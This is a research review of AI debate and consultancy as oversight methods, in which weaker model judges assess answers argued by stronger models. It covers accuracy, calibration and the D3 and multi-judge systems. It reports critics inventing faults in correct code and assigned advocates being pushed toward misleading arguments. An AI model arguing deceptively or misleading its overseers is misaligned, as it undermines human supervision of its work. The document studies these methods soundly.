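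Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that researchers should instead let the consultant choose which side to defend, and that this could even work better than debate. Training rewards the consultant for convincing the judge, and the side it picks becomes the final answer. Suppose arguments for the right answer have an average convincingness of 0.1 and arguments for the wrong one average −0.1, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the more convincing argument wins, debate picks the right answer only about 56% of the time. A consultant that knows the averages but can't predict the random variation does best by always defending the right answer, so it is right every time.

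This assumes that putting two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing they are, which leaves out the main purpose of debate. One reply to Roger points out that a non-expert might accept plausible arguments both that √3 is rational and that it is irrational when hearing them separately, but has to choose between them in a debate. In another reply, a researcher who used the forced version defends the coin toss as a way to measure how much information each method adds. If the consultant is already right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing, without supervising anything. The researcher suggests comparing open consultancy with open debate, where a model also chooses its side.

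Kenton and colleagues made roughly that comparison. In their open debate, one advocate defends the answer it would have given by itself, and its opponent has to defend the other. Judges did somewhat better with a consultant than with a debate when the choosing model was right, but much worse when it was wrong. So when a model is free to choose its side, results should be split by whether it chose correctly, not reported only as a single accuracy figure.

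### Turns and rounds

In a simultaneous round, both advocates write before seeing each other's speech. In an alternating round, the second advocate reads the first one's speech and can answer it immediately. This makes the discussion more natural but gives the second advocate the last word.

The evidence on whether speaking order matters is mixed. Carro and colleagues found that the second speaker won significantly more often in all but one pairing of models, while Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two formats. The second speaker's advantage may come partly from the side it argued. One model chose its side to suit a described judge, often against its own belief, leaving its opponent the other side. The real judge had no such persona, so if the model that chose also spoke first, the second speaker would often have had the easier side.

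The stronger argument for simultaneous speeches is that their order can be swapped within each round without changing the speeches themselves. If the verdict changes, the cause is either the order or random variation in the judge. Swapping alternating speeches would put replies before the arguments they answer, so testing the other order requires a new debate.

Kenton and colleagues found that judges often preferred one position, and more so in debates than in other formats. Running both orders did not significantly change average accuracy, so they suggest randomizing the order instead. That is reasonable for an average over many questions, but the confidence in a single verdict requires both orders, because randomizing leaves the position bias in each verdict's confidence.

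More rounds of debate have not helped much. Kenton and colleagues cut debates from three rounds to one without a significant effect, and Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit from rebuttals. With one simultaneous round, neither advocate answers the other, so the debate amounts to two consultancies side by side. *Confirmation bias* mentions that this "double consultancy" was the strongest baseline in a study that trained models to debate. One round is probably the right default, with a second when an advocate makes a specific claim that needs an answer.

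### Who argues, and what the judge can check

Using the same model for both advocates keeps their skill roughly equal. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* did this with Claude Opus 4.5. When Carro and colleagues had different models debate each other, o3 won more than 70% of its simultaneous debates, even though each model argued both sides of every question. If o3 had argued only one side, its skill would have looked like evidence for that side. So when the advocates are different models, each should argue both sides, which doubles the number of debates.

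If the same model plays both advocates, both may overlook an error that it tends to miss. It may also help to choose advocates from a different model family than the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that two Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability would suggest, and they suspect the judges were biased toward related models.

The judge also needs a way to check the advocates' claims. In some of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, the advocates could read an article that the judge couldn't, and a tool checked whether their quotations appeared in it. A genuine quotation can still mislead by leaving out the next sentence. Every judge in the study did best when it could read the whole article, so hiding the source makes sense for studying debate but not for getting the best verdict.

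For code, the equivalent is a failing input that the judge can run or trace by hand. Access to evidence helps only if the judge checks it. In the pairings where Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from a critic, judges checked much less once the critic had spoken.

### One exchange, with the probabilities recorded

The judge should state a probability before reading any arguments, because otherwise the effect of the debate can't be separated from the judge's prior belief. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* asks judges for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 before and after the debate. On that scale 0 means "not at all confident", so a judge that is guessing between two answers might report 0 or 50. Asking for the probability that answer A is correct is safer for measuring calibration, and it also puts a change of verdict on a single scale. If the judge is a model, the first probability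 can come from a separate run so that it doesn't influence the later one.

In the earlier dice problem, Solution A gives 11/36 as the chance of at least one six in two throws, and Solution B gives 12/36. Suppose a fairly weak judge, before reading any arguments, gives A a probability of 0.45 when A comes first and 0.35 when B comes first, so it leans towards B, the wrong answer, in both orders.

Two copies of one model then argue for two rounds, writing simultaneously in each. In the first round, A's advocate counts outcomes. Of the 36 equally likely pairs of throws, six have a six on the first throw and six have one on the second, but the double six is in both groups, so only 11 different pairs qualify. B's advocate argues that either throw will do and that each contributes 1/6. In the second round, A's advocate adds the objection from the first example, that adding 1/6 for each throw fails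 for six throws. B's advocate answers the counting argument by claiming that the double six should count twice because it contains two sixes.

The debate ends before A's advocate can respond to that last claim, so the judge has to assess it alone. The claim is wrong because 12/36 is the average number of sixes in two throws, while the question asks for the chance of getting at least one. Even if the judge doesn't see this, it can list the pairs of throws that include a six and count them.

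| Probability that A is correct | A first | B first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the arguments | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| After the arguments | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The arguments raised the average by 0.35 and changed the verdict to the right answer. The effect of order also grew, from 0.10 to 0.20. Putting B first before the debate and A first afterwards would have shown a rise of 0.50, of which 0.15 came from switching the order. A single item can show how far the judge moved, but not whether 0.75 is calibrated.

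### D3, a system built on these ideas

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) describes a complete courtroom-style system for comparing two answers. It has assigned advocates, a judge who scores their arguments, and an optional jury that decides the verdict. The details and results here are from the January 2026 version. There are two ways to run the system.

Multi-Advocate One-Round Evaluation (MORE) works as follows:

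1. Three advocates for each answer write separate defenses in parallel.
2. The system merges the three into one defense per answer.
3. The judge scores both defenses from 1 to 20 on each of six criteria, including accuracy, reasoning and how well they address the opponent's points.
4. Five jurors read the anonymized transcript, score both answers and vote. The judge's scores break a tie.

Single-Advocate Multi-Round Evaluation (SAMRE) gives each answer one advocate. After each round, each advocate receives the judge's feedback and the opponent's last argument, then revises its case. The debate stops when the gap between the two scores stabilizes, when its token budget runs out, or after five rounds. The jury then votes as in MORE. Debates lasted 2.71 rounds on average, and 58% stopped by the second round.

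The jurors are copies of one model with different personas, such as a retired ethics professor and a technology entrepreneur. In the main tests, GPT-4-Turbo played every role. The table shows agreement with reference labels on three benchmarks for this method, a single judge, and ChatEval, an earlier system in which several personas discuss the answers.

| | MT-Bench | AlignBench | AUTO-J | Tokens per evaluation (MT-Bench) |
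|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 68.0% | 70.3% | 850 |
| ChatEval | 78.2% | 75.1% | 76.5% | 2,800 |
| D3, MORE | 85.1% | 82.3% | 83.9% | 3,050 |
| D3, SAMRE | 86.3% | 83.5% | 85.2% | 4,650 |

MORE scores 13 to 14 points higher than a single judge and uses about 3.6 times as many tokens. SAMRE scores just over one point higher than MORE and uses about 50% more tokens than MORE does. With Llama-3-70B in every role, MORE's gain over a single judge on MT-Bench falls to 5.6 points, and MORE beats ChatEval by less than a point.

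It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the advocates. A single juror without a persona scored 72.5%, the same as the single judge, so if that juror did read the advocates' arguments, they did not raise its score. Five jurors without personas scored 81.3%, and personas raised that to 85.1%. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from the jury, but they did not test a jury without advocates.

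The jury's reported gain of 10.3 points over a single juror with a persona is hard to reconcile with how often the jurors agreed, which was 89.5% of the time for any two of them. A majority vote gains most over an average juror when the split is three to two in favor of the right answer, and even if every disagreement were of that kind, the gain would be only 7 points. The two settings therefore probably differed in something besides the number of jurors.

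Other numbers conflict too. According to the text, SAMRE costs 4.65 times as much as a single judge, but the token counts give 5.5 times. The text also states that early stopping keeps accuracy at 92%, although SAMRE scores 86.3% on the same benchmark. D3 may still help, but these conflicts are a reason to wait for an independent replication before relying on the size of the gains.

Extra advocates can narrow the score gap between a right and a wrong answer, because the weaker side has more room to improve. This contradicts the theory behind MORE. Harrasse and colleagues claim to prove that taking the best of several defenses always widens the expected gap, provided the better answer tends to score higher. Suppose every defense of the right answer scores 20, while defenses of the wrong answer are spread evenly between 0 and 20. With one advocate each, the average gap is 10. With three advocates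 each, the best defense of the wrong answer averages 15, and the gap shrinks to 5.

D3 measured agreement but not calibration. Harrasse and colleagues report accuracy, Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance), consistency after an order swap, and how often a judge favored its own model family. Consistency after the swap was 94.8% for MORE and 81.7% for the single juror without a persona. They did not ask for a probability at any step, and they report neither a Brier score nor a calibration error.

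The score gap can't be used directly as a measure of confidence, because one of the judge's prompts tells it to aim for feedback that leads to "more divergent scores in future rounds." A widening gap may only mean that the judge followed this instruction. The jury's vote has the same weakness as repeated samples from one judge, since all the jurors run on the same model. Either the gap or the vote could be recalibrated on labelled examples, but the published results don't include that test.

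## Whether advocates make verdicts more accurate

Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate improved a judge's accuracy mainly when the advocates had information the judge lacked. They tested debate on nine tasks, each with 128 questions that had two possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the advocates, and the four judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

In three of the tasks, the advocates could quote an article that the judge could not read. Every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate after a debate than under answer-only judging. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* had already found this on one of the three tasks.

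In the other six tasks, the judge saw everything the advocates saw, and most of the benefit disappeared. On the five text tasks, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Judges were more accurate with a debate than with a consultant who was assigned a side, but when the stronger model could choose its side, they were at least as accurate overall with a consultant as with a debate.

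### Larger gains on code and puzzles

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported much larger gains on problems the judge can see in full. They used 976 programming-contest problems, scored with hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must work out a rule from example grids and produce the exact output grid. One strong model played both the proposer and a critic that was free to agree with it, and a weaker model judged the solution after two rounds of speeches. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

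Most of the solutions were correct, so a judge could look accurate by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore use macro-F1. The F1 score for the label "correct" is

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct solutions the judge approves, FP the number of wrong ones it approves, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for the label "wrong". If 74 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 74%, but its two F1 scores are 0.85 and 0, which gives a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

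Macro-F1 has its own bias toward judges that divide their verdicts more evenly. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 when it answers "correct" half the time, but about 0.40 when it does so 90% of the time. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a follow-up from June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal respond to a commenter who raised this objection. They calculate that the bias could explain about one point of the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pairing on code. They also report the gains in plain accuracy, shown in the last column of the table.

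| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Macro-F1 gain over consultancy, in points (95% interval) | Accuracy gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 10.8 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 28.8% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 10.9 |
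| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 0.6 |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings. In the last two, any gain was probably no more than about three to five points, given the size of the experiment.

The size of the gain depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0. The gain shrank because the judge did much better under consultancy, where its macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.77, and not because it did worse under debate. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable estimate. They did not repeat the puzzles with the simpler prompt, so the gains on the puzzles may also be too high.

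Most of the improvement came from fewer false approvals. As a share of all verdicts, these fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in the three successful pairings, while false rejections hardly changed. In the larger Qwen pairing, false approvals fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all verdicts. About 26% of the programs were wrong, so the judge went from approving roughly 60% of the wrong programs to a third of them.

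Those figures compare debate with consultancy, and a comparison with answer-only judging can give different results. When Opus 4.5 judged alone, it was too strict, and false rejections made up 21.0% of all verdicts. The critic's opening statement cut false rejections to 0.8%, but false approvals rose from 16.0% to 19.2%.

### Is a better critic enough?

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

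The table below compares the macro-F1 of the judge alone, the critic's decision to agree or disagree, and the judge after the debate. The critic's scores are calculated from the published counts of its right and wrong decisions.

| Debater and judge | Judge alone | Critic alone | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
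| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The requirement for a better critic fits these results well. The critic had a lead of at least 12 points wherever debate helped, and no useful lead elsewhere. A more capable model is not necessarily a better critic, since gpt-oss-120B solves more of the programming problems than gpt-oss-20B but was worse at recognizing wrong solutions.

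Another experiment supports this part of the explanation. Elasky and colleagues kept the transcripts from the larger Qwen pairing but replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had played the proposer and critic. The new judge scored 0.80 alone, compared with 0.66 for the original, weaker judge. After the debate it scored 0.84, about the same as the weaker judge had, so the gain over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt as well, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer statistically clear.

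The evidence that the judge has to check the critic's claims is weaker. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and label whether the judge had done its own work, such as tracing the code on an input. With a critic present, the judges in the three successful pairings did their own work in at least 91% of cases. gpt-oss-20B did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, and Qwen3-4B showed a similar drop. No person has verified these labels.

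In one gpt-oss transcript, the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the right answer was 1. The critic pointed to this input but misstated what the program printed. The judge wrongly replied that the program treated 0 as a special case, and approved it with 0.99 confidence.

But each of the five pairings had either both a better critic and a judge that checked, or neither. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic had little to add, so even a careful judge would have gained little. Testing whether checking matters would require pairing a much better critic with a judge that doesn't check.

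The June follow-up casts doubt on how much the successful judges were checking. Qwen3.5-35B's recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. This drop was larger than those for gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B, the judges that supposedly just repeated what they heard. The comparison is confounded because the questions that a good critic gets wrong are probably harder. Even so, Elasky and colleagues now suspect that much of the gain comes from the critic's better classification and that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping". The table supports this, since the judge's score in the successful pairings ended up within about three points of the critic's.

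Telling a judge to check harder can make its verdicts less accurate. The main prompt told Qwen3.5-35B to distrust the proposer's defense and trace the code itself. Removing those instructions raised its macro-F1 under answer-only judging from 0.66 to 0.75. In one debate under the main prompt, the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the judge overruled them, claiming a bug that a line in the code prevents. But gpt-oss-20B did worse without the instructions, partly because it more often returned verdicts in the wrong format. Kenton and colleagues also found that letting judges reason in writing before the verdict made no difference or did harm. They suspect that weak judges then ignored better reasoning from the advocates.

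Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Two of the successes came from puzzles and both failures from code, so the type of task may matter too. The critic and judge always came from the same developer, so they may overlook the same errors.

### What rebuttals add

To test the effect of rebuttals, Elasky and colleagues also ran a version in which the judge sees only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, the judge's verdicts matched those from the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. For the larger Qwen pairing, this version scored 0.85, compared with 0.83 for the full debate, and used about half as many tokens.

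In the smaller Qwen pairing, rebuttals turned 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections, but the error rate stayed almost the same.

More text from the proposer's side doesn't replace a critic either. When a second consultant independently wrote and defended its own solution, macro-F1 did not clearly change in the larger Qwen pairing and fell from 0.69 to 0.64 in the smaller one.

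These results don't show that replies are useless, because even the shortest version includes one. The critic reads the solution before writing its opening statement, whereas in a single round of simultaneous speeches neither side can respond to the other.

### Why the result may not hold for assigned advocates

The critic in these experiments was free to agree, and its choice alone was good evidence of whether a program was correct. In the larger Qwen pairing, the critic agreed with 77% of the programs, and 91% of those were correct. Of the programs it disputed, 85% were wrong. A judge could therefore do well by adopting the critic's decision without weighing the arguments.

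If an advocate is assigned to oppose every solution, its disagreement is not evidence that a solution is wrong, so the judge has to rely entirely on the quality of its argument. In this pairing, the advocate would also have to argue against the 74% of programs that were correct.

Even critics that were free to agree with the proposer sometimes made up faults. They disputed correct programs in 3.0% to 10.7% of all code debates, and correct answers in about 1% of puzzle debates. Invented faults are probably easier to make convincing in code because the judge does not run the program. In one case, the critic skipped a line while tracing a correct program, then repeated the faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the mistake. A critic assigned to disagree would have a much stronger incentive to make arguments like this.

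A commenter on the follow-up described the setup as a grader with extra scaffolding, not an adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues agreed that it is not adversarial. Kenton and colleagues' results are more relevant to assigned advocates on problems where the judge sees everything. They found small and mixed gains, though with much older models.

### An earlier failure and a later test on maths

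Three months before the May results, Elasky and Nakasako, two members of the same team, had found that debate mostly made verdicts less accurate. They tested GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano as the judge, and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B as the judge, on Python tasks and the original ARC-AGI puzzles. Debate was less accurate than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and more accurate in one. Showing the judge only the answers worked at least as well as debate in nearly every condition.

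The worst results came when two GPT-5-mini proposers debated their own Python solutions and both were wrong. The judge was right in 11% of these cases, compared with 62% after two separate consultancies. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that seeing two confident debaters answer each other led the judge to assume that one of them must be right.

The May paper blames faulty reference labels instead. A review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 original Python tasks. For example, one task asks for a series covering a range of dates, including both endpoints. January 1 to January 10 is ten days, but the test accepts only nine. Both debaters returned ten, and the judge's approval was scored as a mistake.

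Faulty labels could explain much of the Python result. Both proposers were right in 82% of the GPT-5 rounds, so a modest number of bad tests could account for many of the solutions marked wrong. However, the team had already partly repaired the tasks used in the February experiments, and it moved to other benchmarks instead of repeating the experiment after the full review.

Bad tests also can't explain the puzzle results, because the correct grid is fixed. With one GPT-5-mini proposer, the judge was right 72.6% of the time after a debate and 78.0% after a consultancy. Debate led to higher accuracy, 80.1% to 75.0%, only when the debaters wrote four versions of each speech and submitted the highest-scoring one.

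The June follow-up added olympiad maths, with 721 to 745 problems per pairing. The table gives the macro-F1.

| Debater and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

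Debate beat consultancy in all three pairings, clearly in the first two. But consultancy did worse than showing the judge the answer alone, because the proposer's defense led the judge to approve more wrong answers. Compared with answer-only judging, debate helped only the larger Qwen pairing. This is the relevant comparison for anyone who would otherwise use a plain judge, and it makes the maths results much less encouraging.

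The maths labels also have a weakness that the same team had described in May. They depend only on the final answer, so a solution can count as correct even if it skips the hardest step of the proof. A critic that objects to the missing step would then count as wrong.

### Debates among several judges

Some systems have the judges discuss the item among themselves, without advocates. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, compared this with a simple majority vote. Seven judges running on the same model give their verdicts, read one another's reasoning and answer again. They stop when they all agree or after ten rounds, and the majority decides.

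The paper claims significant improvements over majority voting. Its best results are for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which rose from 77.8% to 81.8% on LLMBar and from 66.1% to 68.1% on JudgeBench. But on BIG-Bench, a set of reasoning questions, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% and Qwen-2.5-7B from 76.6% to 72.2%. Across all 22 combinations of model and benchmark, discussion was more accurate than majority voting in 15, less accurate in six and tied in one, with an average gain of 0.3 points. Most of the individual differences are small compared with their reported standard errors, which are usually between two and four points.

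Hu and colleagues also prove that discussion beats the initial majority vote, but the proof depends on strong assumptions. At least one judge must start with reasoning that fits the correct interpretation of the task better than any other interpretation, and the judges' responses must be independent once that interpretation is fixed. Responses from seven copies of one model that read each other's answers are unlikely to be independent. On JudgeBench, the seven judges were usually either all correct or all incorrect by the second round of discussion.

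Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) came to a more negative conclusion in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, writing that "Panels usually help, but debates often hurt." They had judges compare every pair among six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders, and counted how often the two orders gave contradictory verdicts. With ChatEval, the discussion system that served as a baseline for D3, Qwen3-4B's contradiction rate rose from 13% to 33% on easy comparisons and from 39% to 65% on hard ones. Qwen3-30B's rate rose from 18% to 26% on easy comparisons but fell from 65% to 52% on hard ones. Even that improvement is doubtful, because elsewhere the paper reports a rate of 41% for the same model on the hard comparisons without discussion.

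Panels of three different models that voted without discussion made slightly fewer errors than their best member. On easy comparisons, a weaker panel had an error rate of 11.6%, compared with 13.3% for its best member. The improvements elsewhere were smaller.

Feng and colleagues measured consistency, not accuracy. Across 13 single judges, inconsistency correlated closely with error rates on two labelled benchmarks, but they did not check whether this also holds for judges that have discussed an item. Their results therefore don't directly contradict those of Hu and colleagues. Neither paper gives much reason to hold a discussion when a vote is available. We would expect roughly this from the critic condition, since in a group of identical judges none is a better critic than the rest.

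### When to expect a gain

For a judge that keeps its verdict whenever the critic agrees with it, the effect of the critic on accuracy is

change = u · P(judge wrong, critic right) − v · P(judge right, critic wrong)

where u is how often the judge gives in when the critic is right, and v is how often it gives in when the critic is wrong.

Suppose the judge alone is right on 75 of 100 answers and the critic on 85. The critic is right on 15 answers that the judge gets wrong, and wrong on 5 that the judge gets right. A judge that always follows the critic gains 15 and loses 5, so it scores 85, the same as the critic. A judge that accepts 90% of the right objections and 20% of the wrong ones gains 13.5 and loses 1, so it scores 87.5, which is 2.5 more than the critic.

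A critic can also help a more accurate judge. Suppose that in 100 cases the judge is right 85 times and the critic 80 times. The critic is right on 8 of the judge's mistakes and wrong on 13 of its correct verdicts. Following the critic every time would lower the judge's accuracy by 5 points, but accepting 80% of the right objections and 20% of the wrong ones would raise it by 3.8. So the critic has to be better than the judge only if the judge can't tell good objections from bad ones. The results so far suggest that many judges can't tell them apart well.

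A critic is therefore most likely to improve accuracy when the judge alone makes many mistakes, the critic catches a good share of them, and wrong answers have flaws the judge can confirm, such as an input on which a program fails. It is least likely to help when the judge is already as good as the critic or misses the same mistakes.

A few hundred labelled examples are enough to estimate roughly how accurate the judge is alone, the critic is alone, and the judge is after reading the critique. If the critic alone is about as accurate as the judge with the critique, it is cheaper to use the critic as the judge, unless the debate was meant to avoid having to trust the stronger model.

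## Whether advocates make confidence better calibrated

Advocates can help a judge without making it right more often, if they make its confidence a better guide to which verdicts are right. A small probability model shows how this could work, and how the same two speeches can instead leave a judge overconfident. Experiments with people have found some evidence of both effects, but there is very little evidence either way for model judges.

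### Why a second advocate could help

Suppose a judge has to choose between two answers, one right and one wrong, and has no reason of its own to prefer either. An advocate for the right answer finds a strong argument 80% of the time. An advocate for the wrong answer finds one 50% of the time, regardless of what the other advocate finds. The judge can tell a strong argument from a weak one and knows both rates.

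A single advocate defends an answer chosen by coin toss. If its argument is strong, the chance that its answer is right is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 62%. If its argument is weak, the chance is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 29%, so the judge should choose the other answer with 71% confidence.

With two advocates, the judge compares their arguments. In 100 items, only the right side has a strong argument 40 times, and only the wrong side has one 10 times. Both sides have one 40 times, and neither does 10 times. When exactly one side has a strong argument, that side is right in 40 of 50 cases. In the other 50, the judge can only guess.

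| What the judge hears | Share of items | Chance that the verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| One advocate, strong argument | 65% | 62% |
| One advocate, weak argument | 35% | 71% |
| Two advocates, one strong argument | 50% | 80% |
| Two advocates, both strong or both weak | 50% | 50% |

The judge is right 65% of the time in both arrangements. The Brier scores differ, though. A calibrated confidence of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), so

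Brier with one advocate = 0.65 · (0.615 · 0.385) + 0.35 · (0.714 · 0.286) = 0.225

Brier with two advocates = 0.5 · (0.8 · 0.2) + 0.5 · (0.5 · 0.5) = 0.205

Strictly speaking, calibration does not improve, because a judge that knows the rates is perfectly calibrated either way. The whole gain is in discrimination, which rises from 0.002 to 0.0225 in the three-part split of the Brier score, while AUROC rises from 0.55 to 0.66. With opposing advocates, someone who accepts only the more confident verdicts can accept half of all verdicts, and 20% of those are wrong. With one advocate, the group with the lowest error rate is 35% of all verdicts, and 29% of those are wrong.

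Recalibration could not produce this gain, because the information that separates the 80% group from the 50% group comes from the second speech.

### How the same debate makes a judge overconfident

The judge has to know how often a wrong answer gets a strong defense. Suppose it believes that the wrong side finds a strong argument only 20% of the time, when the true figure is still 50%. When only one side has a strong argument, the judge works out the odds in favor of that side as

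(0.8 · 0.8) / (0.2 · 0.2) = 16 to 1

and reports 94% confidence. It is right 80% of the time. A user who reads 94% would expect about one error in 17 verdicts and would get one in five.

This judge's Brier score is 0.215, which is better than the 0.25 it would get with one advocate. After a single speech, the same mistaken belief would make it report 80% on every item while being right 65% of the time. Adding the second advocate reduces the overall error but also produces the most exaggerated confidence, on the verdicts that people are most likely to accept without checking. Temperature scaling fitted to labelled examples can correct this particular error. A temperature of 2 lowers 94% to 80% and leaves 50% unchanged.

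A judge can make the same mistake by counting one argument twice. One strong argument against a weak one justifies odds of 4 to 1. If each side restates its case in a second round and the judge treats the restatements as new evidence, the odds become 16 to 1 and the judge's confidence is again 94%.

The model also assumes that the advocates succeed or fail independently. The judge's accuracy doesn't depend on this assumption, but its calibration does. At one extreme, the right side has a strong argument whenever the wrong side does. A lone strong argument is then always for the right answer, so a judge that reports 80% is underconfident. At the other extreme, the two sides never both have a strong argument. Then 70 items in 100 have a lone strong argument, and only 50 of those arguments (71%) are for the right answer. The judge still reports 80%, so it is overconfident.

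Trick questions favor the advocate for the wrong answer, because a tempting misconception gives that advocate good arguments and can hide the refutation from the other. If one model plays both advocates, its strong knowledge of a topic would help both sides, while a misconception in its training would help only the wrong side.

Unequal skill causes a different error. Suppose the stronger advocate finds a strong argument 90% of the time when its side is right and 70% when its side is wrong, and the weaker one 70% and 30%. These rates average out to the original 80% and 50%. If only the stronger advocate has a strong argument, its side is right 75% of the time, but a judge that ignores the difference in skill will report 80%. If only the weaker advocate has one, its side is right 88% of the time, and the judge will again report 80%. If both have one, the weaker advocate's side is right 64%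 of the time, and the judge will report 50%.

Real debates also allow replies, which the model leaves out. If the advocate for the right answer could refute enough false arguments that only 30% of wrong answers kept a strong defense, the judge's accuracy with two advocates would rise from 65% to 75%. So in this model, adding a second speech is enough to make the judge's confidence more informative, but accuracy improves only if advocates can also refute false arguments.

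All of this assumes that the judge can recognize a strong argument. The critic experiments in the previous section suggest that many model judges are poor at that. A judge that responds to length or tone would sort the items by those rather than by the strength of the arguments.

### People judging stories they had not read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used conditions close to those of the model. Judges answered questions about a science fiction story they had not read, with help from human debaters who had read it. In 91% of debates, the judges started between 45% and 55% confident in each answer. After every round, they updated their probabilities and decided whether to continue.

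The experimenters scored each judge by log loss, which rewards honest probabilities, with a small penalty for every extra round. The screen showed judges what they would score if each answer turned out to be right. Judges also saw the correct answer after each debate, so they could learn how often a convincing case was false.

Even with this help, the judges were only fairly well calibrated overall, and they were overconfident when they were very sure. A third of their mistakes came in sessions they ended too early, either after a single round or right after changing their minds. In both cases, the debaters had no chance to answer the reasoning that settled the verdict.

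In 2024, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* repeated the task with GPT-4-Turbo as the advocates. Its main test used 21 human judges, 47 questions and 953 judgments. Debates ran for three rounds, and a tool marked which quotations appeared in the story. In some sessions the judges read a finished transcript, and in others they could question the advocates between rounds. The judges then gave a probability between 5% and 95%.

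Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, and their Brier scores were better (lower) after debates. Higher accuracy alone explains some of that improvement. A judge with the same accuracy who reported 88% confidence after every debate and 78% after every consultancy would get Brier scores of about 0.106 and 0.172, even without being able to tell which answers were more likely to be right.

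There is stronger evidence that confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones. When judges read a finished debate, 65% of their verdicts had a confidence of at least 75%, and 94% of those were right, compared with about 77% of the rest. At every confidence threshold, the verdicts that met it were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. When several people judged the same question, adding up their confidence in each answer raised accuracy after debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%, and worked better than counting votes.

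These judges were underconfident after debates, perhaps partly because they could not report confidence above 95%, and partly because the experimenters had selected them from 30 candidates for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations.

An analysis of the wrong verdicts fits the two-advocate model well. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. To the judge, an honest consultant who has no contrary evidence looks the same as a dishonest one who is hiding some. In debates, the most common problem (67% of mistakes) was that the advocate for the right answer chose poor quotations. These mistakes correspond to the cases in the model where only the wrong side finds a strong argument.

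### People with opinions of their own

The judges in the story experiments had no stake in the answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people already disagree. They asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. The claims came from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers.

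Each person first called a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o advocates or a single GPT-4o consultant, which was right half the time. The models could cite reference sources, and the person could ask questions. Finally, the person judged the claim again. Each setup had 448 sessions.

The last column of the table gives the score for reporting the group's actual accuracy as the confidence on every claim.

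| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 63.2% | 0.272 | 0.233 |
| After debate | 70.1% | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Before consultancy | 61.4% | 0.266 | 0.237 |
| After consultancy | 60.0% | 0.335 | 0.240 |

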